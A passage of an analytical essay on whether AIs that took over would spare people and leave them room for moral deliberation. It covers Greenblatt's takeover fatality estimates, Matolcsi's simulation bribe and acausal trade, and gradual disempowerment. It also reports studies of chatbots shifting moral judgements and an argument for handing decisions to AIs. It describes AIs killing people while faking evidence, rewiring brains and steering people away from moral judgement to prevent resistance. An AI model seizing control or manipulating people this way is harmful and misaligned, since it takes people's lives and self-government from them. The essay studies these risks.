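He also thinks an AI could care about what weak creatures want in many ways, most of which would turn out badly. For example, an AI might grant everyone's wishes, and only the most careful people might survive. It is unclear what satisfying a baby's preferences would mean, or whether the AI should let the baby grow up.

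Soares even doubts that people are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay 5 dollars to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but he would rather spend the same 5 dollars satisfying them in a way that eventually led the fish to learn the meaning of friendship.

Christiano answers that someone who is trying to help other creatures, and sees that they hate the help, will normally try something else. The helper doesn't need a theory of what the creatures would want after perfect reflection. In response, Soares came to think it slightly more likely that an AI would keep people and change them to suit its own tastes instead of killing them. He put the chance of this at one in a thousand or more.

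Christiano seems to have the better argument that some concern for people would appear, at least in an AI that had learned a great deal from them. But Soares is right that "concern" can mean very different things, and those differences matter more for human moral practice than for human survival.

### One person's guesses

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt gives numerical guesses about slight concern for people if misaligned AIs took over. By "misaligned" he means AIs that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions.

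| If misaligned AIs take over | Greenblatt's guess |
|---|---|
| They have at least a small motive to keep people alive | 85% |
| They have a small motive and it is enough to stop industrial expansion from killing most people | 70% |
| They have a large motive, worth more than a thousandth of their resources | 30% |
| Industrial expansion kills everyone | 15% |
| Everyone dies, from any cause | 25% |

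He derived the second figure from the first by allowing for about a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough, for example because the AIs were impatient or in a race (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). The remaining risk of extinction comes mainly from AIs that kill people to take over and from AIs that actively want people dead. He also expected about half of all people to die on average, since many could die even if humanity survived.

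Greenblatt's 85 percent includes AIs that don't care about people themselves but expect someone else to reward them for keeping people alive. He later gave separate guesses for each motive. He put the chance that AIs would themselves care enough to give up more than a ten-billionth of their resources at about 35 percent. He put the chance that trade with others would give them a reason to do so at about 75 percent, provided that they cared about such trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If these chances were independent, the chance of at least one motive would be about 84 percent (1 − 0.65 × 0.25). But he accepts that they are linked. If people, on reflection, would not give up resources to rescue other people, that would be evidence against both.

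Greenblatt's optimism depends more on trade than on kindness. Like Soares, he expects everyone to die if an AI in full control has no concern for people and no outside incentive to spare them.

We can also learn little about freedom from these figures. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI rewires their brains, without their informed consent, so that they approve of it. His estimates of deaths therefore include the most extreme way of suppressing moral practice, but not an AI that keeps people healthy while banning parliaments and public meetings.

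### Two ways to care slightly

An AI could slightly prefer a living Earth to a dead one but still choose an extra galaxy over it every time. This is far from the kind of concern Greenblatt has in mind, which would lead an AI to give up a tiny share of its resources.

Suppose an AI has resources W and gives people an amount y. If it values people's share at a small fixed rate a for each unit, its total value is

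U = (W − y) + a × y.

As long as a is less than 1, each unit it gives to people lowers the total, so it gives them nothing. It makes no difference whether a is 0.01 or 0.99. Now suppose instead that

U = (1 − s) × log(W − y) + s × log(y).

The best choice is then y = s × W. If s is a billionth, the AI gives people a billionth of what it has, so with ten billion galaxies, it would give them ten. The logarithms make the first resources people get extremely valuable to the AI, and later ones less and less valuable.

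The commenter who came up with the peaches example thinks the second kind of concern is natural in people, who often neglect the size of a benefit, and in groups that divide a budget between factions. He considers it a bad fit for AIs trained by reinforcement learning. An AI that handed out fixed shares regardless of the benefit would make worse decisions in many other tasks, so training might remove the habit.

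Greenblatt replies that an AI could care about more than how matter ends up arranged. He thinks people who try to do as much good as possible would probably still refuse to wipe out humanity for one more galaxy, or to kill aliens for their possessions when sparing them would take so little. This restraint concerns how one gets resources as well as how many one ends up with, so neither formula describes it. An AI could want as many paperclips as possible and still refuse to take steel from people who were using it. Greenblatt considers such restraint fairly natural and the commenter does not, but neither has much evidence about a mind far more capable than a person's.

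### Asking a model what it wants

One way to get evidence is to ask current models to choose between outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, those choices are consistent. When enough of its choices are consistent, researchers can give each outcome a number, called its utility, with higher numbers for the outcomes the model tends to choose. *Utility Engineering* (2025) applies a method like this to large language models and concludes that they have coherent value systems and don't merely parrot biases in their training. It also examines how models trade one good against another and discount the future, and whether they seek power or accept correction.

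If language models have values at all, slight concern for people could be one of them. But an exchange rate between two goods shows only which one a model would choose, and perhaps how much of one it would accept for the other, not whether it would set aside a billionth of its resources for people once it controlled galaxies.

The commenter's toy model shows how an answer to a quick question could mislead. Suppose a language model decides what to put in place of a galaxy, and chooses each option with a probability proportional to eᵘ, where u is how much it values that option. There are only two options, a galaxy full of computers and a preserved Earth, and the computers score 5 points more. In a single choice, the model preserves Earth with probability

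1 ÷ (1 + e⁵) ≈ 0.0067,

or about once in 150 galaxies. That would be plenty for people. But replacing a galaxy takes many steps, and the model could change its mind at each. If it had to choose Earth four times in a row, the probability would fall to about two in a billion. What looked like a concern worth more than half a percent would have almost disappeared from its actions.

Soares thinks a language model's skill at sounding caring is weak evidence that it cares, because it has learned to predict what people write, including people who are kind. An actor can play a devoted nurse without having any interest in patients. This is a good reason not to rely on models' descriptions of themselves, but it doesn't show that they lack concern, because a system that learns to predict people might also come to make some choices the way they do.

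Training could strengthen or weaken those habits. Some researchers expect imitation of people to matter less in future systems and reinforcement learning more. Even models from the same developer varied widely in Migliarini and colleagues' tests, so a superintelligence trained differently might have more concern for people than today's systems, or none.

### Rewarding work for a personal assistant

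Small preferences about people could also be harmful. The same commenter asks why an AI that acts on very slight motives would act on the one people would choose. An AI might want to use Earth to make the economy grow, save the ecosystem or maximise obedience to the law. An AI trained as a personal assistant might want a world with lots of rewarding work for a personal assistant.

Some of these preferences would give an AI a reason to suppress moral practice, one that a strictly indifferent AI would lack, so k in the earlier notation would be negative. Each new law is another law people can break, so an AI that wanted perfect obedience might stop parliament from passing any more, including a ban on smacking. An AI that wanted rewarding work might keep people busy and dependent, and discourage them from asking whether they should have an assistant at all.

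Greenblatt thinks an AI could have motives to kill people, or to do something equally bad to them, but he doesn't expect those motives to cause many deaths. He thinks they add about an 8 percent chance of mass death and a 4 percent chance of extinction. Keeping people alive would take few resources, even if the AI did something strange with the rest of Earth. He also argues that an AI that had thought through its values would probably care about something less specific than the people who happened to be alive. This is reasonable, but thinking through its values would also weaken any fondness the AI had for those people in particular, though a general respect for weak creatures might last better.

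### What kind of concern would protect deliberation?

An AI could satisfy a concern for people's survival without leaving them much of a life. It could boil the oceans and keep everyone in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. An AI that liked having people around might not even need real ones. It might be content with simple imitations, just as someone who wants a pet can sometimes make do with a plush toy.

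Concern for people's welfare would rule out a miserable shelter, but it might be bad for moral practice. An AI that cared about Swedish children would have had good reason to ban smacking in 1864, 115 years before the Swedes did. It might have been right, but the Swedes would have lost their chance to work it out for themselves. An AI that felt about people as Soares does about fish might go further and try to improve their characters.

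Even people who believe in respecting others' choices have limits. One participant in the debate imagines a planet of conscious creatures whose established moral view is that the best possible future is one in which they build a superintelligence that turns them and their children into paperclips. The creatures would object strongly if anyone tried to stop them. Many people would want to intervene anyway, and an AI that had learned its morality from people might likewise want to stop some of our customs.

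The most useful concern would therefore be for people's freedom to make up their own minds, even when they were wrong. Another participant thinks that an AI trained on human culture might come to respect the boundaries of creatures that can be wronged. Such an AI would leave existing people alone because they were already there, but it would not want to create people if there were none. Christiano's version might work nearly as well. He thinks that helping others get what they want usually involves respecting their independence, and most people do not want to be stopped from arguing. If an AI cared about people in his sense, k would require almost nothing beyond K.

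This still depends on whether the AI saw people as creatures with views of their own. We ask a dog what it wants, in a way, by watching whether it goes to the door. But a superintelligence might regard people more as we regard trees, which we may protect for centuries without thinking they have opinions about how we do it.

### Powerful strangers

An AI with no concern for people might still spare them if it expected to meet other powerful minds. If it spread through space for hundreds of millions of years, it might come across an alien civilisation or another AI. Either might treat it as a threat after learning that it had killed its makers, and it could not undo the killing.

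An AI could have good reason to spare people even if it thought it very unlikely that it would meet a powerful neighbour that punishes it for killing them. Suppose the chance of such a meeting is one in a thousand, and the punishment would take a thousandth of the AI's resources. The expected loss from killing people is then 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ of its resources, a thousand times more than the billionth it would give up by sparing them.

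However, the AI might be just as likely to meet a neighbour that admired ruthlessness, or one that didn't care what had happened to people. Killing people and faking the evidence might also take fewer resources than sparing them. Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested that advanced AIs could inspect each other's minds for trustworthiness, in which case how an AI had treated people would add little evidence. But an AI might not want to let a stranger inspect its mind if the stranger could be stronger or more deceptive.

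A neighbour would also have trouble telling whether people were well, because an AI could alter their brains so that they smiled at visitors. People who could criticise the AI openly would be better evidence of decent treatment, so an AI that wanted a good reputation might allow this criticism. It would not have that reason to allow it if its neighbours only wanted to know whether people were alive.

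Soares thinks an AI might scan people's brains before killing them and keep the scans in case aliens wanted to buy them. The aliens might then give the copies a small part of their territory to live in. Stored scans would suit more buyers than a living society would, including curious scholars and collectors who wanted a human zoo. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted to do something to people that those people considered as bad as death. But the scanned people couldn't deliberate about anything until someone bought the scans and ran them.

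### Ten planets for one

An AI might also suspect that its world was a simulation, run to see how it would treat people. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes giving AIs a good reason to suspect this. If people build a superintelligence that shares their goals, they should later use some of their resources to simulate worlds like ours just before an AI takes over. If the simulated AI leaves people alone, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms people, it gets at most a computer to run on.

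An AI that took over the real world would not know whether it was in one of these simulations. Let p be the probability it gives to being in one. If it spares people, it gains ten planets if it is simulated and loses one, Earth, if it isn't. The average gain in planets is

10 × p − 1 × (1 − p).

At p = 0.5, this comes to 4.5 planets. The AI does better by sparing people if p is greater than 1/11, or about 9 percent.

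However, the AI would lose more from being delayed than from giving up Earth. Even a month's delay would put a quarter of a galaxy out of reach on average, and ten planets would not make up for that. Matolcsi therefore suggests that the simulators offer more. He estimates that an AI delayed by a year would lose at most a hundred-millionth of the resources it could reach, even if aliens were expanding towards it. He thinks enough people would be willing to give a ten-millionth, which is again ten times as much.

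Running more simulations would raise p, but it wouldn't improve the offer to an AI that cares only about expected value. Suppose that for every world in which such an AI takes over, there are q worlds in which people succeed. In each of those, people run N simulations and divide a total payment G among the AIs that pass. For each real AI there are then q × N simulated ones, and each of them gets G ÷ N. Sparing people is worthwhile if

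q × N × (G ÷ N) = q × G

is greater than the price, f. N cancels out. With f at a hundred-millionth and G at a ten-millionth, q must be greater than 0.1, so there must be at least one success for every ten failures. Matolcsi accepts this, but he would still run many simulations, because some AIs might be more impressed by the likelihood of being in one than by the average payment.

Another commenter argues that a victorious AI could also run simulations, which would reward earlier versions of itself for ignoring people. If AIs usually won, it would have far more resources for these simulations than people would. He concludes that simulations can't get people more than ordinary bargaining would, which is a share roughly proportional to their original chance of winning. The formula gives much the same result. If people in the successful worlds gave away everything they had, G would be 1, and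 they could get at most a share q.

The proposal therefore depends heavily on how often people succeed, and Soares thinks this may be very rare. A person who gives humanity a 20 percent chance is expressing uncertainty about an outcome that may already be almost settled. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, events that could go either way go both ways in different branches of reality. If success would take 75 such events in a row, each with even odds, only about one branch in 4 × 10²² would succeed. Soares calculates that the survivors would then struggle to obtain a single star for the others, even if they traded away all their matter. Matolcsi replies that we should count successes among all civilisations roughly like ours, including any that took a different path 200 years ago, and not only among branches that start from the present.

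The survivors also might not give up the promised planets. By then their own friends would be safe, and they might have better uses for the planets. One critic compares Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever gets rich, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi thinks an adult might well keep such a vow if it cost him only a hundred-millionth of his fortune. That seems right about some people, and a few rich and sentimental survivors might be enough to fulfill the promise.

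Soares also asks why simulators would reward kindness to people in particular. They might reward an AI for pursuing its own goals well, or for filling the universe with tiny corkscrews. If the AI thought it was as likely to be rewarded for killing people as for sparing them, the two possibilities would cancel out. Matolcsi considers humanity's successful descendants the most obvious candidates for running the simulations, since they would have a special reason to simulate Earth at this point in its history.

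Timing may be a bigger problem. Matolcsi's offer requires the AI to alter itself so that it will never harm people, and to do this before it is clever enough to find out whether its world is real. An AI that waited could find out first, and Soares expects it to be able to, because the real world contains far more computing power than any simulation of it. The offer would then be worthless to an AI that had been in full control for a long time, unless it had already altered itself.

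If the offer worked, it could protect people's deliberation as well as their lives. Matolcsi asks the AI to let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, and to intervene only as needed to stop them from destroying themselves or building another dangerous AI. He would give the AI ten planets for leaving people alone, with deductions for anyone it killed while taking over, and only two for keeping everyone as software in a virtual world. An AI hoping for the full reward would have no reason to interfere with a debate about smacking children, though it might stop engineers from developing another AI.

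### Deals without contact

Matolcsi regards his proposal as a form of acausal trade, in which two agents who can never communicate each do something for the other because each predicts the other will do the same. Suppose people in a successful world would make some paperclips if, and only if, AIs in other worlds spared the people there. A paperclip maximiser that could predict this might spare people, even though it would never see those paperclips. For the trade to work, the maximiser would have to care about paperclips wherever they were, and each side's choice would have to depend on a correct prediction of the other's.

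Soares's main reply is that an AI keeps such bargains only if doing so gets it more of what it wants, not because it likes cooperating. Suppose people today have an AI locked in a box and release it because they think there is an even chance that it will share the universe with them. They would also release a treacherous AI that looked the same, so the AI gains nothing by keeping its side of the bargain. To make a real bargain, they would have to understand its mind well enough to know what it would do much later. Soares suspects that people who understood an AI that well could instead build one that was on their side.

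Distant civilisations might understand the AI well enough, but he doubts they would pay much for people on Earth. They would have many other uses for their resources, and could create flourishing lives with fewer resources in places they already controlled. They would also have to pay many different AIs, since some might want paperclips and others giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi answers that people in a successful world could simulate the different AIs that might have taken over and pay each kind in proportion.

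Greenblatt is more hopeful than Soares because people need so little. Even if nearly all distant civilisations had better uses for their resources, a small fraction might be willing to offer enough. Soares doesn't rule this out, but he imagines people getting at most a small asteroid, where they could live for what would feel like a few million years.

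## If moral practice were tolerated, would it still decide anything?

People on Soares's asteroid could argue about right and wrong for as long as they lived, but their conclusions would affect nothing beyond the asteroid. An AI that tolerated moral practice could leave people in a similar position on Earth.

### Power to and power over

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes several kinds of power that people could lose to AI. An AI has power over people if it can get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't. Such power can be harmless, as when a basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, and the players agree to this and benefit from it. Bales calls power over someone domination when it is illegitimate.

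"Power to" is the capacity to do a wide range of things. Bales is mainly interested in the capacity to build a good life, including finding food and shelter, making friends and doing something worthwhile. He calls its loss "incapacitation". An AI can gain power to do things without anyone else losing it, just as a researcher who cures cancer may get rich while other people get healthier.

People could live well and take orders from nobody but still have no influence on anything large, which neither kind of loss quite describes. Bales calls this disenfranchisement, meaning that humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation. An AI that forced the Swedish parliament to reject the smacking ban would be dominating its members. If the AI let them pass the ban and let Swedes live by it, but decided alone what to do with the rest of the solar system, Swedes would have lost only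 their say in civilisation's future.

Some philosophers think an AI dominates people if it can control them illegitimately, even if it never does. By that standard, toleration would normally involve domination, because an AI can tolerate only what it could have stopped. Bales mostly sets this kind of domination aside, since very capable AIs would plausibly have that ability, and asks when they would use it.

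Bales thinks AIs would have most reason to control people if they were strong enough to do so but still wanted people's work or feared their opposition. He calls this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone" but is not sure it exists, since any AI able to control people might already have little use for them. An AI more capable than this might leave people alone, but it would not have to give them a say in anything. Bales imagines people keeping most of Earth's resources while AIs use the rest of the Milky Way to build their own civilisation. He leaves it somewhat open whether this would count as disempowerment, because people could still flourish.

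### Four galaxies out of four billion

Nesov, in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, thinks that if AI development continues on its present course, people will probably live as well as anyone can on a tiny share of the universe's resources, while AIs decide everything else. Nesov estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach. If AIs gave people a billionth of them, people would have four galaxies and no say over the rest.

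Nesov gives several reasons this might take little of an AI's resources. A superintelligence would want nothing from people, unlike farmers with their pigs, so it would have no reason to make their lives worse. It could use a fraction of the resources it had already given them to keep them from causing trouble. Without enlarging that share, it could also make their lives much better by giving them knowledge and technology, which it would have in abundance. Only matter would be scarce, so a larger share is all it would be reluctant to give them.

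Letting people deliberate about morality would take almost no energy, but acting on their conclusions could take a great deal. If people decided that half the Sun's output should go to helping other species, and the AI obeyed, it would give up about a billion times as much energy as it would by leaving Earth its sunlight. An AI that cared slightly about people could therefore save some effort by letting them deliberate, and far more by not acting on what they decided.

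People's decisions could still matter within their own share. An AI that had left Earth to people would gain nothing by overturning Sweden's ban on smacking children, and enforcing a different rule would take some effort. It would probably forbid only a few things, such as building a rival superintelligence. Bales similarly suggests that an AI could protect itself by restricting access to a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do.

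None of this would by itself protect people from a strictly indifferent AI. Nesov assumes that AIs would care about people roughly as much as we would care about an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which most of us would not let die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources. One commenter objects that this balance is very fragile, because people would die out if AIs cared a little less, and AIs would start to take people's opinions into account if they cared a little more.

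The balance seems less fragile than that. An AI that gave people a thousandth of everything would be a million times as generous as one that gave them a billionth, but both AIs would decide nearly everything themselves. The lower limit is more worrying, because if an AI was in a hurry and stripped Earth first, people would not survive to benefit from its generosity.

### When institutions stop needing people

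People could also lose their influence without any AI seizing control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this might happen as AI replaces people in one role after another:

1. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because people vote, shop and campaign, and partly because these institutions can't run without people's work, taxes and cooperation.
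2. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in most of these roles, and organisations that keep people in charge lose out to those that don't.
3. Institutions then lose less when people refuse to cooperate, so strikes, boycotts and votes have less force behind them.
4. Where institutions already profit from things that are bad for people, AI makes them better at pursuing those things.
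5. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in others. For example, companies that grow rich from AI can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion in their favour.

A state funded by taxes on wages needs healthy, educated and fairly cooperative workers. Kulveit and colleagues think this need has been one of the main reasons states built schools and extended political rights. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have much less reason to do either. Parliament might still meet, and its members might be as sincere as ever, but ministers could ignore them without losing revenue.

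The process could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked and none had indifferent goals or wanted power. The institutions themselves would become indifferent, in the sense that their success would no longer depend on how people fared.

Moral practice might even look healthier than before. Kulveit and colleagues compare this stage to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped their artists produce more elaborate traditional work and reach more people, and links between tribes are stronger. Yet these cultures have little influence within the states that surround them. In a worse version, AIs outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford what they need to live.

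The main criticism of this account is that it leaves out human resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that the account's feedback loops only ever make things worse. He expects people to organise, resist and sometimes reverse the trend, as they have with earlier technologies. Even the expectation of disempowerment could change what happens. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. In the same way, people who believe that AI will push them aside might start a political conflict long before AI is able to do so.

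The open letter and the bills in the United States in 2026 support Jedlička, because people began to organise while companies still depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect economic pressure to weaken it in politics and culture. They seem right about the later stages, because a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. People who waited until AI had replaced them would have lost one of their best means of resisting. The slide therefore gets harder to stop as it goes on, but it is not inevitable from the start.

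*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more sceptical. It estimates that such outcomes are about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, and asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerged.

### A superintelligence that thinks ethics is a mistake

People might keep all their institutions and still stop trusting their own moral judgement. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, considers a superintelligence that works out its own moral principles, intends to act on them and revises them when it finds inconsistencies. Lu asks how such an AI might regard human ethics, without claiming that anyone will build one.

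The AI might adopt an error theory about human ethics, on which all human moral judgements are false. Lu thinks this view would be convenient for the AI. Human error theorists have to explain how people would stay fair and cooperative without morality, but the AI could offer its own ethics as a replacement. It would probably then ignore people's moral views in its decisions, and it might advise them to give up moral language. People might take this advice after seeing the AI succeed at many difficult decisions. Moral abolitionists argue for a similar result, but here people would be relying on the AI's record rather than on an argument.

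Lu also describes an effect in the other direction. People tend to trust advisers who seem sincere and share their norms, so an AI that called all their moral beliefs false might lose their trust. Lu doesn't say which effect would be stronger.

Relying on the AI's record raises another difficulty. If the AI cured a disease, that would be good evidence that it understood medicine. But to count its moral decisions as successes, people would have to judge, for example, that they were fair or that they prevented suffering, and the AI would be telling them that all such judgements are false. They could consistently admire its results only by some other standard, such as whether they got what they wanted. People aren't always consistent, though, and a long run of good results might persuade them anyway.

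An AI with indifferent goals would have no ethics in Lu's sense, because it would not intend to do what is right. It could still tell people that morality was a mistake. If it worried about what they might decide, talking them out of moral judgement could take fewer resources than watching everyone and would provoke less resistance than shutting down parliaments.

### How far AI advice moves people

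Chatbots can already change people's moral judgements, at least in experiments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated a set of moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements and four with a control chatbot.

The first chatbot moved people's ratings in the direction it argued for, whether stricter or more lenient. The shifts ranged from 0.74 to 1.58 in Cohen's d, a measure of effect size on which anything above 0.8 is conventionally large. Two weeks later, they had grown to between 1.04 and 2.07. The control conversations didn't change people's ratings. People didn't realise the first chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing.

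These results are striking for such brief conversations, but 53 people is a small group, and an effect that grows over two weeks is unusual, so someone should repeat the experiment. The conversations also didn't shift how severely people wanted to punish wrongdoers. A person can rate a scenario differently without changing their values in general.

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) tested younger and older adults on two well-known dilemmas. In the first, they could save several people from a runaway trolley by switching it to a track where it would kill one person. In the second, they could save them only by pushing someone off a footbridge into its path. After reading an AI's arguments against their answer, 32 percent reversed it in the first dilemma and 37 percent in the second. The paper compares this with earlier research in which people gave other people's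 advice only about 20 to 30 percent of the weight in their own judgements. But the share of people who reverse their answer is not the same measure as the weight each person gives to advice, so the comparison doesn't show that AI is more persuasive than a person.

It also matters why people change their minds. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an AI's recommendations influenced moral judgements about as much as social pressure from other people did when the AI gave reasons, and less when it didn't. This is partly reassuring, since changing one's mind for a good reason is an ordinary part of moral practice. But in interviews, many of the people who had seen the AI's reasoning mentioned its intellectual superiority, its access to humanity's ethical norms and its freedom from emotional bias. Some of them may have accepted the reasons because they came from an AI, much as Lu fears.

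None of these experiments tested whether people would give up moral judgement altogether. They also involved only one person and one AI at a time. A campaigner at a Swedish parents' meeting could win over a few people, and an opponent could win them back the following week. If everyone took advice from the same AI, it could move a whole country in one direction, and people would have fewer neighbours who disagreed.

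### Should people hand over some decisions?

Some writers think people should want to give up part of their influence. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post published by the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because they could be more virtuous than people, much more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. Almost every past society did things that we now find appalling, and it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. For example, most people have never thought about whether the suffering of wild animals matters.

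The proposal has demanding conditions. People would first need strong evidence that the AIs were not secretly pursuing other aims. The AIs would also have to be good at philosophy, have coherent preferences, be willing to change their values for good reasons, and have a record of good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company.

Bentham's Bulldog gives three answers to the charge that this would disenfranchise people. Most future minds may be digital, and digital minds would have no say if only people had power. People could also keep the solar system while AIs decided what to do with everything beyond it. And democracies already let elected representatives make most decisions.

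The comparison with representatives is weak, because voters can remove representatives at the next election. People who had handed most of their power to AIs might have no way to take it back, and would have to rely on the AIs' willingness to reconsider. The offer of the solar system is more attractive, because it would include all the Sun's light and people would have agreed to the division instead of having it imposed on them.

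An AI with indifferent goals would fail these conditions, and Bentham's Bulldog also worries about amoral AIs taking control of most of the world's resources. The argument therefore doesn't defend an indifferent AI that ignores what people decide. But if it is right, people could lose their influence over most of the universe and still have reason to welcome what happened there.

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about handing power to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, though he had also said that in many cases they should stay in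 charge even if they made worse decisions than AI would. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that he did not address his earlier remarks.

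In public, the executives all say they want people to keep control of society, and none of them objects to AI doing more of the work. But it can be difficult to hand over the work without also handing over control. An AI can drive a car while people set the speed limit. If AIs also collected the accident figures, drafted the traffic laws and advised each legislator how to vote, people would still officially set the limit, but it would be hard to say what they had decided.

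Others in the industry expect people to lose control whether or not they choose to. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this the "silent consensus" and urges people to reject it. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says that people in the industry hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who held a similar view. He did not want an AI to rule over people permanently, but he could see no other option once superintelligence arrived, and he preferred it to everyone dying. People who think losing control is inevitable may help to bring it about, because they have little reason to resist.

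### The six who voted no

Suppose people kept arguing as seriously as ever, without deferring to an AI, but their conclusions had no large-scale effects. One could still call this moral practice, because much of morality concerns how people treat those around them. When the mother in Astrid Lindgren's story put her son's stone on the kitchen shelf, she could act on her decision without parliament. People can also deliberate without getting their way. The six members of the Swedish parliament who voted against the smacking ban didn't change the outcome, but they took part in the decision as much as the other 259.

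The six could have won, however, if enough colleagues had agreed with them. Nobody could win in a parliament whose votes had no effect. Members could take any position without having to live with the result, and voters would have no reason to hold them responsible. They would also find it harder to learn from their mistakes. The Swedes learned what their ban meant partly by living under it, and their courts were still working out the details nearly forty years later. After a few generations without such experience, debating law might become more like debating whether Hamlet should have killed his uncle sooner, which people can do with care and insight but without having to act on the answer.

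This second view seems right about decisions that people cannot influence, but under most versions of toleration there would still be some that they could. If an AI left Earth to them, people could still ban smacking, forgive a brother or send someone to prison. If they believed that AIs were mistreating digital minds in another galaxy, they could condemn it and teach their children that it was wrong, but they could not stop it unless the AIs cared what they thought.
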